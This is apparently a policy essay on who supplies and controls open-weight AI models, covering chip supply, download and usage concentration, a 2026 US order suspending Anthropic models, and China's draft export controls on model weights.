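Huawei is the largest alternative outside the United States. Epoch AI expects it to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1% as much in 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. By then, Epoch expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much usable high-speed memory and to get nine times as much compute from each gigabyte, which together give it a 99-fold advantage in compute.

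Huawei is building large data centres with its own chips. The one at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, has computing power equivalent to about 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). That is 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Software is another weakness. Epoch AI's *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will keep preferring Western chips for training when they can get them. Huawei produces so few chips that other countries can hardly rely on it to replace Nvidia.

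The shortage has also affected Moonshot, which had to pause new sign-ups during the rush that followed Kimi K3's launch, according to Interconnected. Interconnected says the company almost certainly needs other hosts to meet demand. This supports the argument that power goes to whoever owns the computers, since even the developer of a leading open-weight model depends on other companies' chips to serve its customers.

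### Who gains from efficiency

Developers keep finding ways to get the same results from less compute, which might be expected to help organisations with few chips catch up. In a model that Pilz, Heim and Brown published in 2023, greater efficiency does let more organisations reach a given level of capability, but it also moves the largest owners of compute further ahead. A simple formula shows why:

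effective compute = compute × efficiency

Suppose training a good medical assistant takes 50 units of effective compute. A small developer has 10 units of compute and a large one has 1,000, and each unit initially provides one unit of effective compute. Then someone discovers a method that makes every unit ten times as productive. The small developer now has 100 effective units and can train the assistant for the first time. The large one has 10,000, still 100 times as many, and can train something that nobody could train before.

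Like the lag in months, the remaining gap matters little for a job that the smaller model already does well enough. But if the large developer's model is used to attack a network and the small developer's model is used to defend it, the small developer may be no safer than before, because the attacking model has improved too.

The example assumes that both developers can use the new method. A large developer that keeps its methods secret pulls further ahead, and a small one could narrow the gap by doing the same. According to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*, Moonshot claims that Kimi K3's design is about 2.5 times as efficient as Kimi K2's, but it published a detailed technical report and three of its training tools along with the weights. OpenAI and Google can use anything in the release that improves on their own methods, and they have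 far more chips than Moonshot.

Efficiency has a similar effect on running models. If Kimi K3 needed eight chips instead of 16, the university could run two copies instead of one, while the company with 100,000 chips could run 12,500 instead of 6,250. The largest owners are still buying chips, too. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* projects that, if trends continue, the leading AI supercomputer in 2030 will have two million chips and cost $200 billion.

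### The next version

Someone who wants a better model than the one they downloaded usually has to wait for a developer to release one. Moonshot's first Kimi model was closed, and Alibaba has tried offering the most advanced version of its Qwen model only through its own cloud, according to Interconnected. Either company could keep its next model closed.

Users could then switch to another developer's model or train the old one further. But training a model takes much more memory than running it, because the chips also have to store how each parameter should change. A common method needs about 16 bytes per parameter, or 45 TB for Kimi K3. That would fill the memory of 40 H200 servers, which have 320 chips in total, 20 times as many as one running copy needs. Other methods use less memory by leaving the original weights unchanged and training a small number of extra parameters. They could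 teach Kimi K3 a hospital's terminology and record-keeping, but they are unlikely to make it as capable as the next frontier model.

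## Who supplies open-weight models and who uses them

A hospital that runs Kimi K3 today will eventually need some developer to publish a replacement. It can be fairly confident of getting one if many developers in several countries publish good models, but much less so if one company publishes most of them. Downloads, paid use and national adoption are all evidence of how concentrated the supply is, but who is ahead depends on the measure.

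### Concentration by company and by country

Economists often measure market concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which is the sum of the squares of every supplier's percentage share:

index = (share 1)² + (share 2)² + (share 3)² + …

A monopoly scores 100², or 10,000, and ten equal suppliers score 10 × 10², or 1,000. Squaring the market shares gives larger suppliers disproportionate weight. One company with half the market adds 2,500 points, while five companies with a tenth each add a total of 500.

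Suppose six developers each have an equal share (16.67%) of the market for open-weight models, and five of them are in the same country. The index by company is 6 × 16.67², or 1,667. If each country counts as a single supplier, the index is 83.33² + 16.67², or 7,222, compared with 5,000 for two equal suppliers. The market is therefore highly concentrated by country, even though it is fairly competitive by company.

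Which figure matters depends on the threat. If one developer raises its licence fees, customers can turn to five others. If the government of the larger country bans its developers from publishing new weights, only one developer will be left to supply new models.

### Downloads from 2020 to 2025

*Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) traced 2.2 billion downloads of 851,000 models from Hugging Face between June 2020 and August 2025. The models include image generators and speech recognisers as well as language models. Four of the study's nine authors work at Hugging Face, and the study uses the company's internal records.

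Automated software inflates raw download counts. For example, vLLM's automated tests repeatedly download a small, outdated model that hardly anyone uses. Longpre and colleagues therefore counted at most one download per user per day and left out models with fewer than 200 downloads. For market shares, they also ignored downloads made more than a year after a model was created, because much of that later traffic comes from software that downloads the model without using it.

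Until late 2022, Google, Meta and OpenAI together had 40% to 60% of downloads, and American developers as a whole had more than 60%. On the 10,000-point scale, the index in 2021 was about 3,000 by developer and 6,000 by country. (The study lists the two figures in the opposite order, but grouping developers together can never lower the index.)

Stable Diffusion was then released as an image generator that anyone could download and adapt. Thousands of hobbyists published their own versions, many of them for a particular artistic style. The share of downloads from developers outside the top 20 rose from 20% to more than half, even when Longpre and colleagues credited each adapted model to the developer of its base model. In a sample of the most popular models, companies' share of downloads fell from 69% in the period up to 2022 to 37% in 2025.

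Chinese companies' share of downloads rose later, mainly through DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen models. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese developers had 17.1% of downloads and American ones 15.8%. Most of the other downloads were of models made by people with no stated affiliation (33.8%) and international online groups (23.8%), which the study doesn't assign to any country. Without these, China had about 40% and the United States 37%. DeepSeek and Qwen alone had 14% of all recent downloads, and the concentration measures began to rise again in 2025.

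Although the years from 2022 to 2024 look like the dispersal that supporters of open weights predict, a hobbyist who teaches Stable Diffusion to imitate watercolours has not become an alternative supplier of image generators. Neither have groups such as LM Studio's community become alternative suppliers, since they compress other developers' models or convert them to run on ordinary computers. Three of these groups accounted for more than 22% of recent downloads. Kaffee and Longpre (2025) argue in *Policymakers Overlook How Open Source AI Is Reshaping Global Power* that such groups increasingly determine which models are practical for ordinary developers. This gives them some influence, but they would have no new Qwen models to convert if Alibaba stopped publishing them.

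Most downloads are also of very small models. The average downloaded model in 2025 had 20.8 billion parameters, but the median had 406 million, about 1/7,000 as many as Kimi K3. A few users with powerful machines raise the average. Download counts therefore provide little evidence about who can use models close to the frontier.

Over the same period, developers disclosed less about how they made their models. In 2022, 79.3% of downloads were of models whose training data was disclosed and available. By 2025, that share had fallen to about 39%, and models whose developers disclosed nothing about their data accounted for 43% of downloads. If the developer of one of these undisclosed models stops developing it, anyone who wants to rebuild it will have to find their own data.

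### Qwen's lead among language models

Lambert and Brand, who want to encourage investment in open models, give newer figures in *The ATOM Report* (2026). They track about 1,500 language models, excluding image generators and most of the other software in the earlier study. Chinese developers overtook American ones in total downloads in late July 2025 and have since pulled far ahead.

| Developers' region | Total downloads by March 2025 | Total downloads by March 2026 | Growth |
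|---|---|---|---|
| China | 97 million | 1.15 billion | 11.9-fold |
| United States | 177 million | 723 million | 4.1-fold |
| Europe | 65 million | 163 million | 2.5-fold |

China's share of these downloads is 56%. This figure is not comparable with the 17.1% that Longpre and colleagues found, because Lambert and Brand count only language models, include repeated downloads by the same user and assign every model to a region.

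Alibaba's Qwen models account for most of the Chinese total. They had 942 million downloads by March 2026, which leaves about 208 million for all other Chinese developers combined, fewer than the 476 million for Meta's Llama models. In February 2026, Qwen models were downloaded 153.6 million times, more than twice the combined total for eight other leading developers. China's lead in downloads therefore depends on Alibaba continuing to publish its models.

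The shares are different when measured by how much work the models do. Lambert and Brand also report that Chinese models processed 72.7% of open-model tokens on OpenRouter in January 2026, led by DeepSeek with 31.1% and Xiaomi with 27.2%. These figures and the download totals are detailed enough to put approximate limits on the index.

| Market | Index by developer | Index by country or region |
|---|---|---|
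| Six equal developers (invented) | 1,667 | 7,222 |
| Language model downloads to March 2026 | 2,700 to 3,000 | 4,500 |
| Open-model tokens on OpenRouter, January 2026 | 1,700 to 2,700 | 5,300 to 6,000 |

OpenRouter is much closer to the invented case. Its customers had several strong Chinese developers to choose from, so no single developer could dictate terms to them. But an order from the Chinese government could affect all of those developers, and Hindustan Times reported in July that the government was considering limits on foreign downloads.

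Developers also build on the Chinese models they download, as Hedlin feared. In February 2026, 70% of the new adapted models on Hugging Face had a Chinese base model, up from 10% in November 2023, and nearly all of those used Qwen. The share with a European base model had fallen from a peak of 58% to 4%. If a government outside China adapted Qwen into a national model, that model would count toward the Chinese share.

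Researchers rely on Chinese models too. *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (2026) examined scientific papers and found that 44% of those using a single family of models in 2026 used an open-weight one. Chinese models accounted for 60.5% of that open-weight use. Google's Gemma appeared in 1.9% of papers and OpenAI's gpt-oss in 0.7%. Qwen appeared in 62.1% of papers that used several families, though researchers may have included it only for comparison.

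American developers do better among large models. Small models get more downloads, so Lambert and Brand also compared each model with others of similar size and age. By that measure, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b and Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Super had 17 to 20 times the expected downloads, while DeepSeek V3.2 and GLM 4.7 had fewer than expected. Much of Qwen's lead comes from models small enough to run on a laptop. Six of them, with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters, had about as many downloads in February 2026 as all the models from six rival developers.

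Download counts don't measure how much a model is used. A bank that downloads Kimi K3 once and serves it to 50,000 employees from its own machines adds one to the total, while a programmer whose test software fetches a small Qwen model every hour might add 24 a day. Cloud companies often keep their own copies, and some users download from other sites, such as ModelScope. Lambert and Brand argue that the broad trends are still correct because the other available measures of use show the same trends, but those measures also mostly miss private hosting.

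### What customers pay for

Use is easier to measure when customers pay for each request, as they do on OpenRouter. *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy* (Nagle and Yue, 2025) found that closed models processed 80% of OpenRouter's tokens on average and earned more than 95% of its revenue. Their share of revenue is higher because they cost about six times as much as open models. If open models cost $1 per unit and closed models cost $6, 20 units of open use would bring in $20 and 80 units of closed use would bring in $480, or 96% of the total.

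Open models were cheaper, scored about 90% as well as closed ones on benchmarks, and caught up within three to six months. Some customers chose a closed model that cost more and scored lower than an available open one. Nagle and Yue calculated that average prices would fall by more than 70% if all of these customers switched. On OpenRouter, they would have saved between $104 million and $146 million in 2025. Nagle and Yue estimate savings of $24.8 billion across the whole market, but this figure is much less certain because OpenRouter handles just under 1% of the market.

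They suggest several reasons why customers might stay with closed models, including the cost of switching, trust in a familiar brand, distrust of foreign models and a lack of information. They could not tell from their data how much each reason mattered. If the main obstacle is the cost of switching, a closed provider could raise its prices considerably before many customers left, even with a cheap open-weight rival available. But a company that stayed only because it hadn't heard of GLM-5.2 could leave once it learned of the model.

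Customers may also be paying for quality that benchmarks miss. Interconnects' *What comes next with open models* argues that many of the most impressive improvements in closed models don't show up on public benchmarks. This fits the experience of Cloutier and colleagues, who kept using Fable 5 even though Kimi K3 scored higher on their tests. If this is the main reason customers pay for closed models, the savings that Nagle and Yue calculated are much too high, because customers who switched would lose something they value.

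Google, Anthropic and OpenAI's combined share of use on OpenRouter fell from 55% in January 2026 to 33% in June, according to Dawn, and DeepSeek led by a clear margin. Tunguz reported in *The Thriving Ecosystem of Open Models* that, in one snapshot, open-weight models had 69.1% of the tokens that could be classified as open or closed, nearly the reverse of the split that Nagle and Yue had found. By early December, Chinese laboratories had reached the 73% that CNBC reported.

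Cost was one reason. In July, the average task in Artificial Analysis's tests cost $2.75 with Fable, 95 cents with Kimi K3 and 4 cents with DeepSeek's best model, according to Hindustan Times. Another reason was the US order that took Fable 5 offline in June. Oren Michels, who runs Barndoor AI, told Dawn that a large company might have bought from only Anthropic or only OpenAI a year and a half earlier, but that nobody buys from just one now.

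The leading American laboratories lost share on OpenRouter in June even though use of their models grew. Hindustan Times reported that they and the leading Chinese laboratories had about equal use in May. In June, use of the American models rose by two-thirds and use of the Chinese models tripled, so the American share of their combined use fell from 50% to 36%. Some customers probably replaced Claude with DeepSeek, but others may have kept Claude for difficult work and given DeepSeek jobs that had previously been too expensive to automate.

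The closed laboratories may also still earn most of the money. If closed models cost six times as much as open-weight models, as they did in Nagle and Yue's data, their 30.9% of the tokens would bring in about 73% of the revenue. Open-weight models would need 86% of the tokens to earn half. The price ratio has probably changed since 2025, but a company that charges much higher prices can lose most of a market by volume and still have more money than its rivals to train the next model.

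Developers of open-weight models don't receive all the revenue from their own models. DeepSeek charged 28 cents per million tokens for its V4 Flash model in July, while the cheapest outside host charged 18 cents. This competition between hosts, which supporters of open weights promised, saves customers about a third of the price but takes sales away from the company that paid for the training. Interconnects expects the closed laboratories to become an oligopoly like today's cloud market, and open models to create more value overall but divide the revenue among many companies.

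OpenRouter's figures probably exaggerate how easily customers in general would switch. Developers use the service because it lets them change models easily, so the customers most likely to switch are overrepresented. The figures exclude companies that buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, people with a ChatGPT subscription, and hospitals that run models on their own machines. Longpre and colleagues considered OpenRouter but decided against using it, partly because it attracts extra demand for models that lack a paid service elsewhere. The fall from 55% to 33% is strong evidence that flexible customers moved, but weak evidence that a bank with software built around Claude would switch.

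### Who uses AI in each country

Microsoft estimates how many people in each country use generative AI, whether open or closed. According to ETN's *Suomi jää tekoälyn käytössä Pohjoismaiden hännille*, 18.8% of the world's people aged 15 to 64 used it in the second quarter of 2026. The United Arab Emirates led with 73.3%, followed by Singapore with 64.3%. Heute's *Österreich bei KI-Nutzung weltweit auf Platz 18* reports that the United States, home of most of the leading closed laboratories, ranked 21st with 33.0%.

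AI use is higher in richer countries, but whether the gap is widening depends on the measure. In the first half of 2025, 22.9% of working-age people in the richer countries of the Global North used AI, against 13.1% in the Global South. A year later, the figures were 28.8% and 16.2%. The difference grew from 9.8 percentage points to 12.6, while the ratio barely changed, from 1.75 to 1.78.

Free weights can do little about some causes of the gap in AI use between the global North and South. Microsoft's *Global AI Diffusion Q1 2026 Trends and Insights* (2026) reports that 65.7% of people in the South have internet access, compared with 90.1% in the North. Dividing each region's rate of AI use in that quarter by its rate of internet access reduces the North's lead from 1.8-fold to 1.3-fold. Poorer electricity supply and digital skills in the South may explain some of the remaining gap.

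Closed models also provide some of the language support that LeCun expected from open ones. Microsoft reports that ChatGPT use in South Korea surged after OpenAI released GPT-5, which was much better at Korean than earlier models. On one difficult benchmark, GPT-5 scored slightly higher in Japanese than in English. A Korean user who wants fluent answers may therefore see little need for a locally adapted model. But LeCun also wanted many assistants so that they would reflect different values, and speaking good Korean does not make an assistant reflect Korean values.

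Microsoft estimates these rates from anonymised data on its own products, adjusted for each country's devices, internet access and population. Someone who asked a chatbot one question counts the same as someone who uses it all day. The estimates also miss some newer AI services, according to ETN, and Microsoft expects China's figure to rise when the next edition includes more of them.

DeepSeek's popularity varies widely by country. Microsoft estimated that in the second half of 2025 it had 89% of the market in China, 56% in Belarus and 49% in Cuba (ClickOrlando, 2026), but very little in North America and Europe. It also did well in Russia and Iran. American services are restricted in many of these places, so people there may have chosen DeepSeek because it was available. Our World in Data notes in *Estimated share of working-age adults who use generative AI* (2026) that Microsoft's data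 is thin for Russia, Iran and parts of China. The estimates are therefore least reliable in several of the countries where DeepSeek seems strongest.

The services Western companies host themselves are therefore only part of the competition for users. Munga (2026) argues in *China and the United States Are Running Different AI Races in Africa* that the US government concentrates on reaching the frontier and neglects the race to spread AI. She writes that African developers choose models for practical reasons, such as whether they can afford them, access them and keep some control.

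Most ordinary users do not choose a model that way. In many countries where DeepSeek became popular, it was the default chatbot on phones from Chinese companies such as Huawei. A student in Minsk who uses the app depends on DeepSeek just as a ChatGPT user depends on OpenAI. The published weights help her only if someone else runs the model and she can access that service.

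## How governments and companies can withdraw access

The student in Minsk can use DeepSeek only while the company offers the service and no government stops it. In June 2026, a US government order cut customers off from Anthropic's best models overnight. Four months later, the Chinese government proposed controls on the most capable Chinese models, but its draft mainly covers weights that developers have not yet published.

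### The American order of June 2026

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the US government. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the letter required the company to suspend access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that an American official confirmed the letter came from the Commerce Department.

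The letter gave no details of the danger. Anthropic believed that officials had learned of a jailbreak, a way to get around the models' safeguards. It considered the weaknesses minor and common to other companies' models, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026).

Anthropic switched off both models for everyone, including Americans, because it had no way to block only foreigners. A provider usually knows which company pays the bill but not the nationality of each employee using the model. Anthropic's other models stayed online, so customers could go back to an older version of Claude. If providers start checking nationality to avoid another total shutdown, the government will find it easier to target the next order at foreigners alone.

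On 26 June, a second letter exempted "certain trusted partners". Public access to Fable 5 returned on 30 June, after 18 days, according to *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026). Mondaq's *Choosing Between U.S. And Chinese AI Models* gives the date as 1 July and adds that Fable came back with extra safeguards, while Mythos stayed limited to approved American institutions. The government never published any of this in the Federal Register, where it normally announces new rules.

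Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the letter's legal basis. The Commerce Department can use a confidential "is informed" letter to tell a single company that it now needs a licence for a particular export. The department has often sent these letters to American chip companies about particular Chinese buyers, but Just Security calls the breadth of the June letter unprecedented. The regulation cited in that letter concerns military intelligence in a set of countries that includes Russia, China and Venezuela, but the order applied equally to civilians elsewhere, such as a nurse in Toronto.

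Lawyers also doubt that using Fable is an export. When an American company "releases" technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States, the law treats this as an export to that person's country. But the Commerce Department explained in 2016 that potential access is not a release. Fable's users never see its weights or code, and the department has treated cloud computing as a service outside these rules.

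The government could reply that access makes distillation possible, and Anthropic has itself accused Chinese laboratories of distilling its models. But Harvard Law Review points out that programmers can also, with a lot of effort, reconstruct source code from a finished program, and the regulations still don't count sharing the finished program as this kind of export. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) thought the government's authority was plausible but the facts were unclear. He has also raised the possibility that a single answer from a model could count as controlled technology if it contained information needed to build a controlled item. However, the letter named the two models and didn't mention any particular answers.

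It is unclear whether sanctions law would have worked better. Sanctions can cover cloud services, as the American sanctions on Russia do, but Congress has exempted informational materials, and a model's answers arguably qualify.

These doubts did little to help customers in June, because even a customer with a strong case can't expect a final judgment in 18 days. The company Legion Legaltech sued the government on 23 June, and Fable was available again about a week later.

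The government's legal position would be different for open-weight models. Harvard Law Review accepts that giving someone a model's weights is probably a release of technology. But the regulations exclude software already widely available. An order might therefore stop an American developer from sending unpublished weights abroad, but it would be much harder to apply to Muse Spark Open, which anyone can already download.

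### Whether the order was a kill switch

At the G7 summit in June, President Macron of France warned that if the United States could "turn off the switch" overnight, both the economies that build on American AI and the American companies that sell it would suffer. According to Mondaq, he was speaking at a lunch attended by President Trump and the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI.

In *The Anthropic episode*, Christakis (2026) disputes that the order was a deliberate "kill switch" against Europe. He thinks it may have been a legitimate response to a security problem, or a disproportionate one, but not an attack on allies. CEPA, a think tank on US-European relations, calls the order a kill switch and argues that it was meant to stop attackers but hurt the people who defend networks.

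A hospital in Lyon would have lost Fable for 18 days whatever the government's motive, but the motive matters for predicting the next order. If officials acted because Fable was dangerous, any American developer with an equally capable model could receive a similar order, and a French customer would gain little by moving from Anthropic to Google. If they acted because of a quarrel with Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply chain risk in February, a second account with Google would be good protection. Just Security mentions speculation that the government had singled Anthropic out, but the government gave no public explanation at the time.

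Rasser blames the lack of a standard process for assessing the security risks of frontier models. Without one, officials who hear of a problem can use emergency export controls or private pressure, with few options in between. A published test with graduated remedies would make cut-offs more predictable, but foreign customers would still depend on the US government, which would set the test.

### The Chinese draft of October 2026

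Chinese officials had been considering limits on foreign downloads since at least July. On 16 October, China's Ministry of Commerce (MOFCOM) and Ministry of Science and Technology asked for comments, in MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026) ("Announcement No. 48 of 2026"), on a list of 40 technologies whose export they want to ban or restrict by licence. Of these, 23 concern AI.

The most important entry for open-weight models covers the core technology of large models. According to ChinaTalk (2026), this includes the weights, versions saved during training, source code, the model's design, and techniques for faster training and inference. A developer would need a licence to export any of these if the model met at least one of three tests.

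| Test | Draft threshold | Chinese models above it in October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Computation used in training | 10^26 operations | None released; the largest used about 2 × 10^25 |
| Size | 2 trillion parameters | Kimi K3, ERNIE 5.0, Qwen 3.8 Max and Qwen3.8-2.4T-A95B |
| Standing | Top ten in the world for performance, use, safety, training efficiency or something similar | Uncertain, because the draft names no ranking |

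Kimi K3 passes the size test easily but is probably far below the computation threshold. Researchers commonly estimate training computation like this:

training operations ≈ 6 × parameters used per token × number of training tokens

Kimi K3 uses only 104 billion of its 2.8 trillion parameters for each token, so it would reach 10^26 operations only after training on about 160 trillion tokens. A model that used all 2.8 trillion would reach that total after about 6 trillion tokens. A threshold based only on computation would therefore miss many of the large Chinese models, whose developers use only some of the parameters for each token because they are short of chips. The size test covers these models, though ChinaTalk notes that a developer could deliberately stay just below two trillion parameters.

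The ranking test is the vaguest. Rankings often disagree, and a cheap model could enter a top ten through popularity alone. Colville's *CAICT Warns of a Robotics Bubble* gives the example of DeepInfer, a program that DeepSeek published four days after the announcement. DeepInfer helps models run faster and supports DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash, then the most used model on OpenRouter. If the ministries accept OpenRouter as a ranking, a program like DeepInfer might need a licence even though it isn't a model.

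The draft makes two concessions to open-weight developers. First, it exempts technology that is already public through an open release or an academic paper, which protects the copies of Kimi K3 that people have already downloaded. New models aren't exempt, because they become public only when their developers release them. The second concession is that the ministry promises an automatic licence for these releases, which it would approve almost as soon as the developer files its report.

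Colville points out that China has no established procedure for automatic licences in technology exports. Automatic licences for goods usually take ten working days, a delay that a hospital waiting for the next Kimi model would hardly notice. But in 2025 the ministry badly disrupted the world's supply of rare earths, a group of metals used in magnets, by delaying ordinary export licences. It could do the same with models if it stopped treating their licences as automatic.

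China's draft export controls would make some technologies ineligible for any export licence. Akin's *New Chinese Export Control Measures Tighten Restrictions* (2026) lists AI that writes malicious code and changes it to evade detection, if it meets certain thresholds and could attack critical infrastructure, defence or core government systems. If a successor to GLM-5.3 met those criteria, Z.ai could not lawfully publish it worldwide. The draft would also forbid exporting models trained on "core data", the most sensitive category in Chinese data law.

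### The duty to register

The licensing rules are only a proposal, but a duty to register exports took effect on 16 October. Until the final rules arrive, a Chinese company has to register with the commerce ministry before it does any of the following with a listed technology:

1. transfers ownership of it abroad;
2. licenses it for use abroad;
3. comes under a foreign owner or controller;
4. does anything else the ministry later specifies.

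*技术出口目录修订* ("Revising the technology export catalogue"; Jincheng Tongda & Neal, 2026) gives the licensing of model weights as an example of the second case. The third case resembles that of Manus, a Chinese start-up that had moved to Singapore before Meta agreed to buy it in December 2025. The Chinese government had the deal reversed after a security review. Under the new rules, a developer could not escape Chinese control over its technology by moving its headquarters first.

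The announcement does not mention publishing weights as a separate case, but the registration form has a question about exports made without a contract, which ChinaTalk thinks may refer to open releases. ChinaTalk found no earlier revision of the list that required registration while the rules were still a draft. It sees the requirement as a way for officials to find out what companies export before deciding what to license.

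Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November, nearly three weeks after the registration duty took effect. The model is well above the size threshold, so the duty did not prevent the release of the world's strongest open-weight model. The draft may even have encouraged the release because developers had a reason to publish before the final rules, as ChinaTalk notes.

The comment period ended on 15 November, but the ministries do not seem to have adopted the rules by early December. On 20 November, Akin still described the scope of the controls as unsettled, and Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *China Proposes Expanded Export Controls On AI, Biomedicine And Solar PV Technologies* (2026), posted on 3 December, calls them a proposal.

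### Services and weights

The American order used export law to cut off a service whose users never received the weights, whereas the Chinese draft would mainly restrict the weights and leave most services alone. China's commerce ministry explained in published answers to journalists that foreigners could keep using a restricted model without a licence through an app, a website or a programming interface, or in a lightweight version on their own devices. Installing the full model on computers abroad would count as an export, although a Chinese company that used its own foreign cloud could get an automatic licence.

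| | US order of June 2026 | Chinese Announcement 48 |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A private letter to one company about a security concern | A listed technology; for large models, training computation, size or ranking |
| Who loses access | Foreign nationals on paper, everyone in practice | Nobody so far; later, foreigners who want unpublished weights, if officials refuse a licence |
| Weights already released | No effect, since both models were closed | Outside the draft controls |
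| Future releases | Officials could send another letter about a new model | Developers need a licence, which should be automatic for open releases |
| Possible appeal | A lawsuit, or persuading the Commerce Department | Comments on the draft until 15 November; the announcement describes no appeal |

The Chinese draft leaves services alone, but services are the form of access that a government or company can most easily switch off later. If officials granted few licences and developers responded by offering their best models only as services, a bank in Mumbai could still use the next Kimi through Moonshot, but it would have no copy of its own. Its access would depend on Moonshot and the Chinese government, much as Fable customers depended on Anthropic and the US government in June. Mondaq makes a similar point about today's Chinese models, which are free of an American off switch but connected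 to another "in a different capital".

### American proposals against Chinese models

A government can also ban its citizens from using a foreign model, and several American politicians want such a ban. The White House had decided against one by September, but weaker measures were under discussion in November.

| Proposal | Who would have to change | Where it stood |
|---|---|---|
| Companies disclose their use of Chinese models on their websites | American companies such as Airbnb | Under discussion in the administration on 18 November |
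| No Chinese models in federal systems or contract work | Agencies and their contractors | Recommended by two House committee chairmen on 20 November; federal civilian agencies already exclude DeepSeek |
| No Chinese models in sensitive parts of critical infrastructure | Operators of critical infrastructure | In the same recommendations |
| Sanctions on developers that distil American models | Chinese developers and anyone dealing with them | A House bill in April; the Treasury secretary raised the possibility in July |

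Reuters' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use* (2026) describes the disclosure plan, citing three sources who did not make clear how much support it had. The plan would aim to embarrass companies into choosing other models without angering industry or Beijing. Reuters noted that officials had not yet restricted or punished Chinese AI companies.

The recommendations on government systems and infrastructure come from a seven-month investigation by Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, who chair the House committees on homeland security and on China. Yeni Şafak's *Lawmakers urge ban on Chinese AI models in US systems* reports that they made twelve recommendations in all. Both are Republicans, and their party lost its House majority in November, so the proposals will need support from Democratic committee leaders starting in January. Moolenaar also co-sponsored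 the sanctions bill, which would have the government identify Chinese and Russian organisations that copy American models without permission, according to Bloomberg's *US House to weigh penalties on AI model copying by Chinese firms*.

After a ban, an American hospital with Kimi K3 on its own machines would still have the model but could not lawfully use it, and a hospital that wants to keep its licence to operate would switch it off. The ban would not stop a criminal gang that had downloaded the same model. Released weights therefore protect users much better against a foreign government than against their own.

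Officials would also struggle to find out who was using the models. Uren (2026) reports in *China Is Winning The Open-Weight AI War* that open-weight models, most of them Chinese, received 60% of American requests on OpenRouter in August. According to the House report, such figures could greatly understate use because they miss private hosting.

There is little evidence so far that these models endanger American companies. Uren calls the report's account of the risks "a bit handwavy", since its main warning is that ordinary security checks might miss something, which is true of any AI system. The companies examined had taken precautions, and those at DoorDash and Airbnb don't depend on trusting the developer. DoorDash treats all the models' inputs and outputs as untrusted. Airbnb told Reuters that it runs its few Chinese models through approved American hosts and keeps its data separate.

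Uren worries more that American companies will come to depend on Chinese developers because Chinese models are good enough and much cheaper. American models can cost up to 30 times as much per token. He wants the US government to support American open-weight models, because companies will otherwise keep choosing Chinese ones. That support would also help users elsewhere, since a hospital in Nairobi could download the American models too.

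### Chips and the next Chinese model

The US government can also limit what Chinese developers publish by controlling their access to chips. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on 16 November on a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in data centres abroad. A week later, it added seven South-East Asian companies to its trade blacklist, including Megaspeed, a large Nvidia customer accused of helping to supply restricted chips to China.

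Congress was considering stricter limits at the end of November. One proposal for the annual defence bill would permanently ban selling the most advanced chips to China and renting them to Chinese customers remotely. Leaders of both parties in the House supported adding chip restrictions to the bill. By May, in contrast, the Trump administration had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, though none had shipped.

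These measures don't affect Kimi K3.1 Pro, but they could delay its successor. A foreign company waiting for that successor therefore depends on the Chinese government, which may have to license the release, and on the American government, whose policy affects whether Moonshot can get enough chips to train the model.

### Decisions by developers

Developers also withdraw or withhold access for their own reasons, without relying on export rules. Anthropic chooses which organisations may use Mythos. It also restricted the use of Fable 5 to build competing models, which limited what paying customers could do with a model they already had. The developer of a closed model can usually make such decisions quickly, constrained only by its contracts and the risk of losing customers.

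A developer of open-weight models has less power over its existing users. If it decides to stop publishing, it can only keep its next model closed, as Meta has done with Muse Wonder and Alibaba has tried with its most advanced Qwen model. Users of earlier Muse and Qwen models kept them.

The coding company Anysphere built its own model, Composer 2, on a version of Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, and SpaceX has since bought the company. If Moonshot disliked the new owner, it could refuse a special licence for a future model, but it could not take back the weights Anysphere had already adapted. Airbnb is similarly protected from losing access to Qwen, as long as at least one of its approved hosts continues to run the model.

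The effects of withholding weights grow with time. If the length of the tasks models can complete doubles every four months, an open-weight model four months behind the best models can complete tasks half as long. If no developer released a better open-weight model for a year, the lag would grow to 16 months, or four doublings, and the difference would be sixteenfold. A ministry that used an open-weight model to defend its network would still have that model, but it would fall further behind the best models every month.

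### How secure the supply is

The four Chinese models above the size threshold come from three companies, Moonshot, Baidu and Alibaba. ChinaTalk expects the next releases from DeepSeek, Xiaomi, Z.ai and Meituan to exceed it too. If they do, the Chinese government will have a say over almost every strong new open-weight model from China. Meta and Amazon could keep publishing, but the US government might be able to block a release it considered dangerous if it acted before the weights were public. Together, the two governments could then stop most new strong open-weight models from being released.

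The Chinese government has given several signs that it does not want to withdraw access to open models. Its ministry says the new AI rules have two aims, safety and encouraging open-source AI. It proposed automatic licences for open releases when it could have required ordinary ones. Colville expects open-source releases to continue much as before, and believes the ministries are more interested in monitoring than obstructing them. Open source is central to the Chinese leadership's AI strategy, and cheap Chinese models help it win influence in poorer countries.

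The ministry also promised to make exports easier among members of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO), a new body based in Shanghai. This would apply to technology needed for training people, sharing technology and writing common rules. Joining might give a government in Africa or South-East Asia a more secure supply of Chinese models. But the promise suggests that countries outside the organisation could get less favourable treatment. Altman's proposed international forum could have the same effect.

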